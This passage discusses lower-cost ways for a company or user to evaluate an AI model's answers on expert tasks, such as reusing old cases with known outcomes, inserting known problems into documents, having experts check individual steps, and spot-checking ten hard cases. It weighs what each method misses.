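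Several substitutes take less work, but each tests something slightly different. A company can use old cases whose outcome it now knows, though a recent model's training data may include accounts of the well-known ones. It can also insert a known problem into a document, such as an unusual termination clause in a contract, and see whether the model finds it. This only tests problems that someone thought to insert, which are probably easier to find than the ones nobody thought of. Or an expert can check the individual steps of a few answers, which takes less time than writing complete answers, but the expert may miss something that the model left out.

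If even these tests are too expensive, the user can still have an expert check the model's answers on ten difficult cases. Ten cases are far too few to show that the model is reliable, but the user will probably find out if it gets half of such cases wrong.
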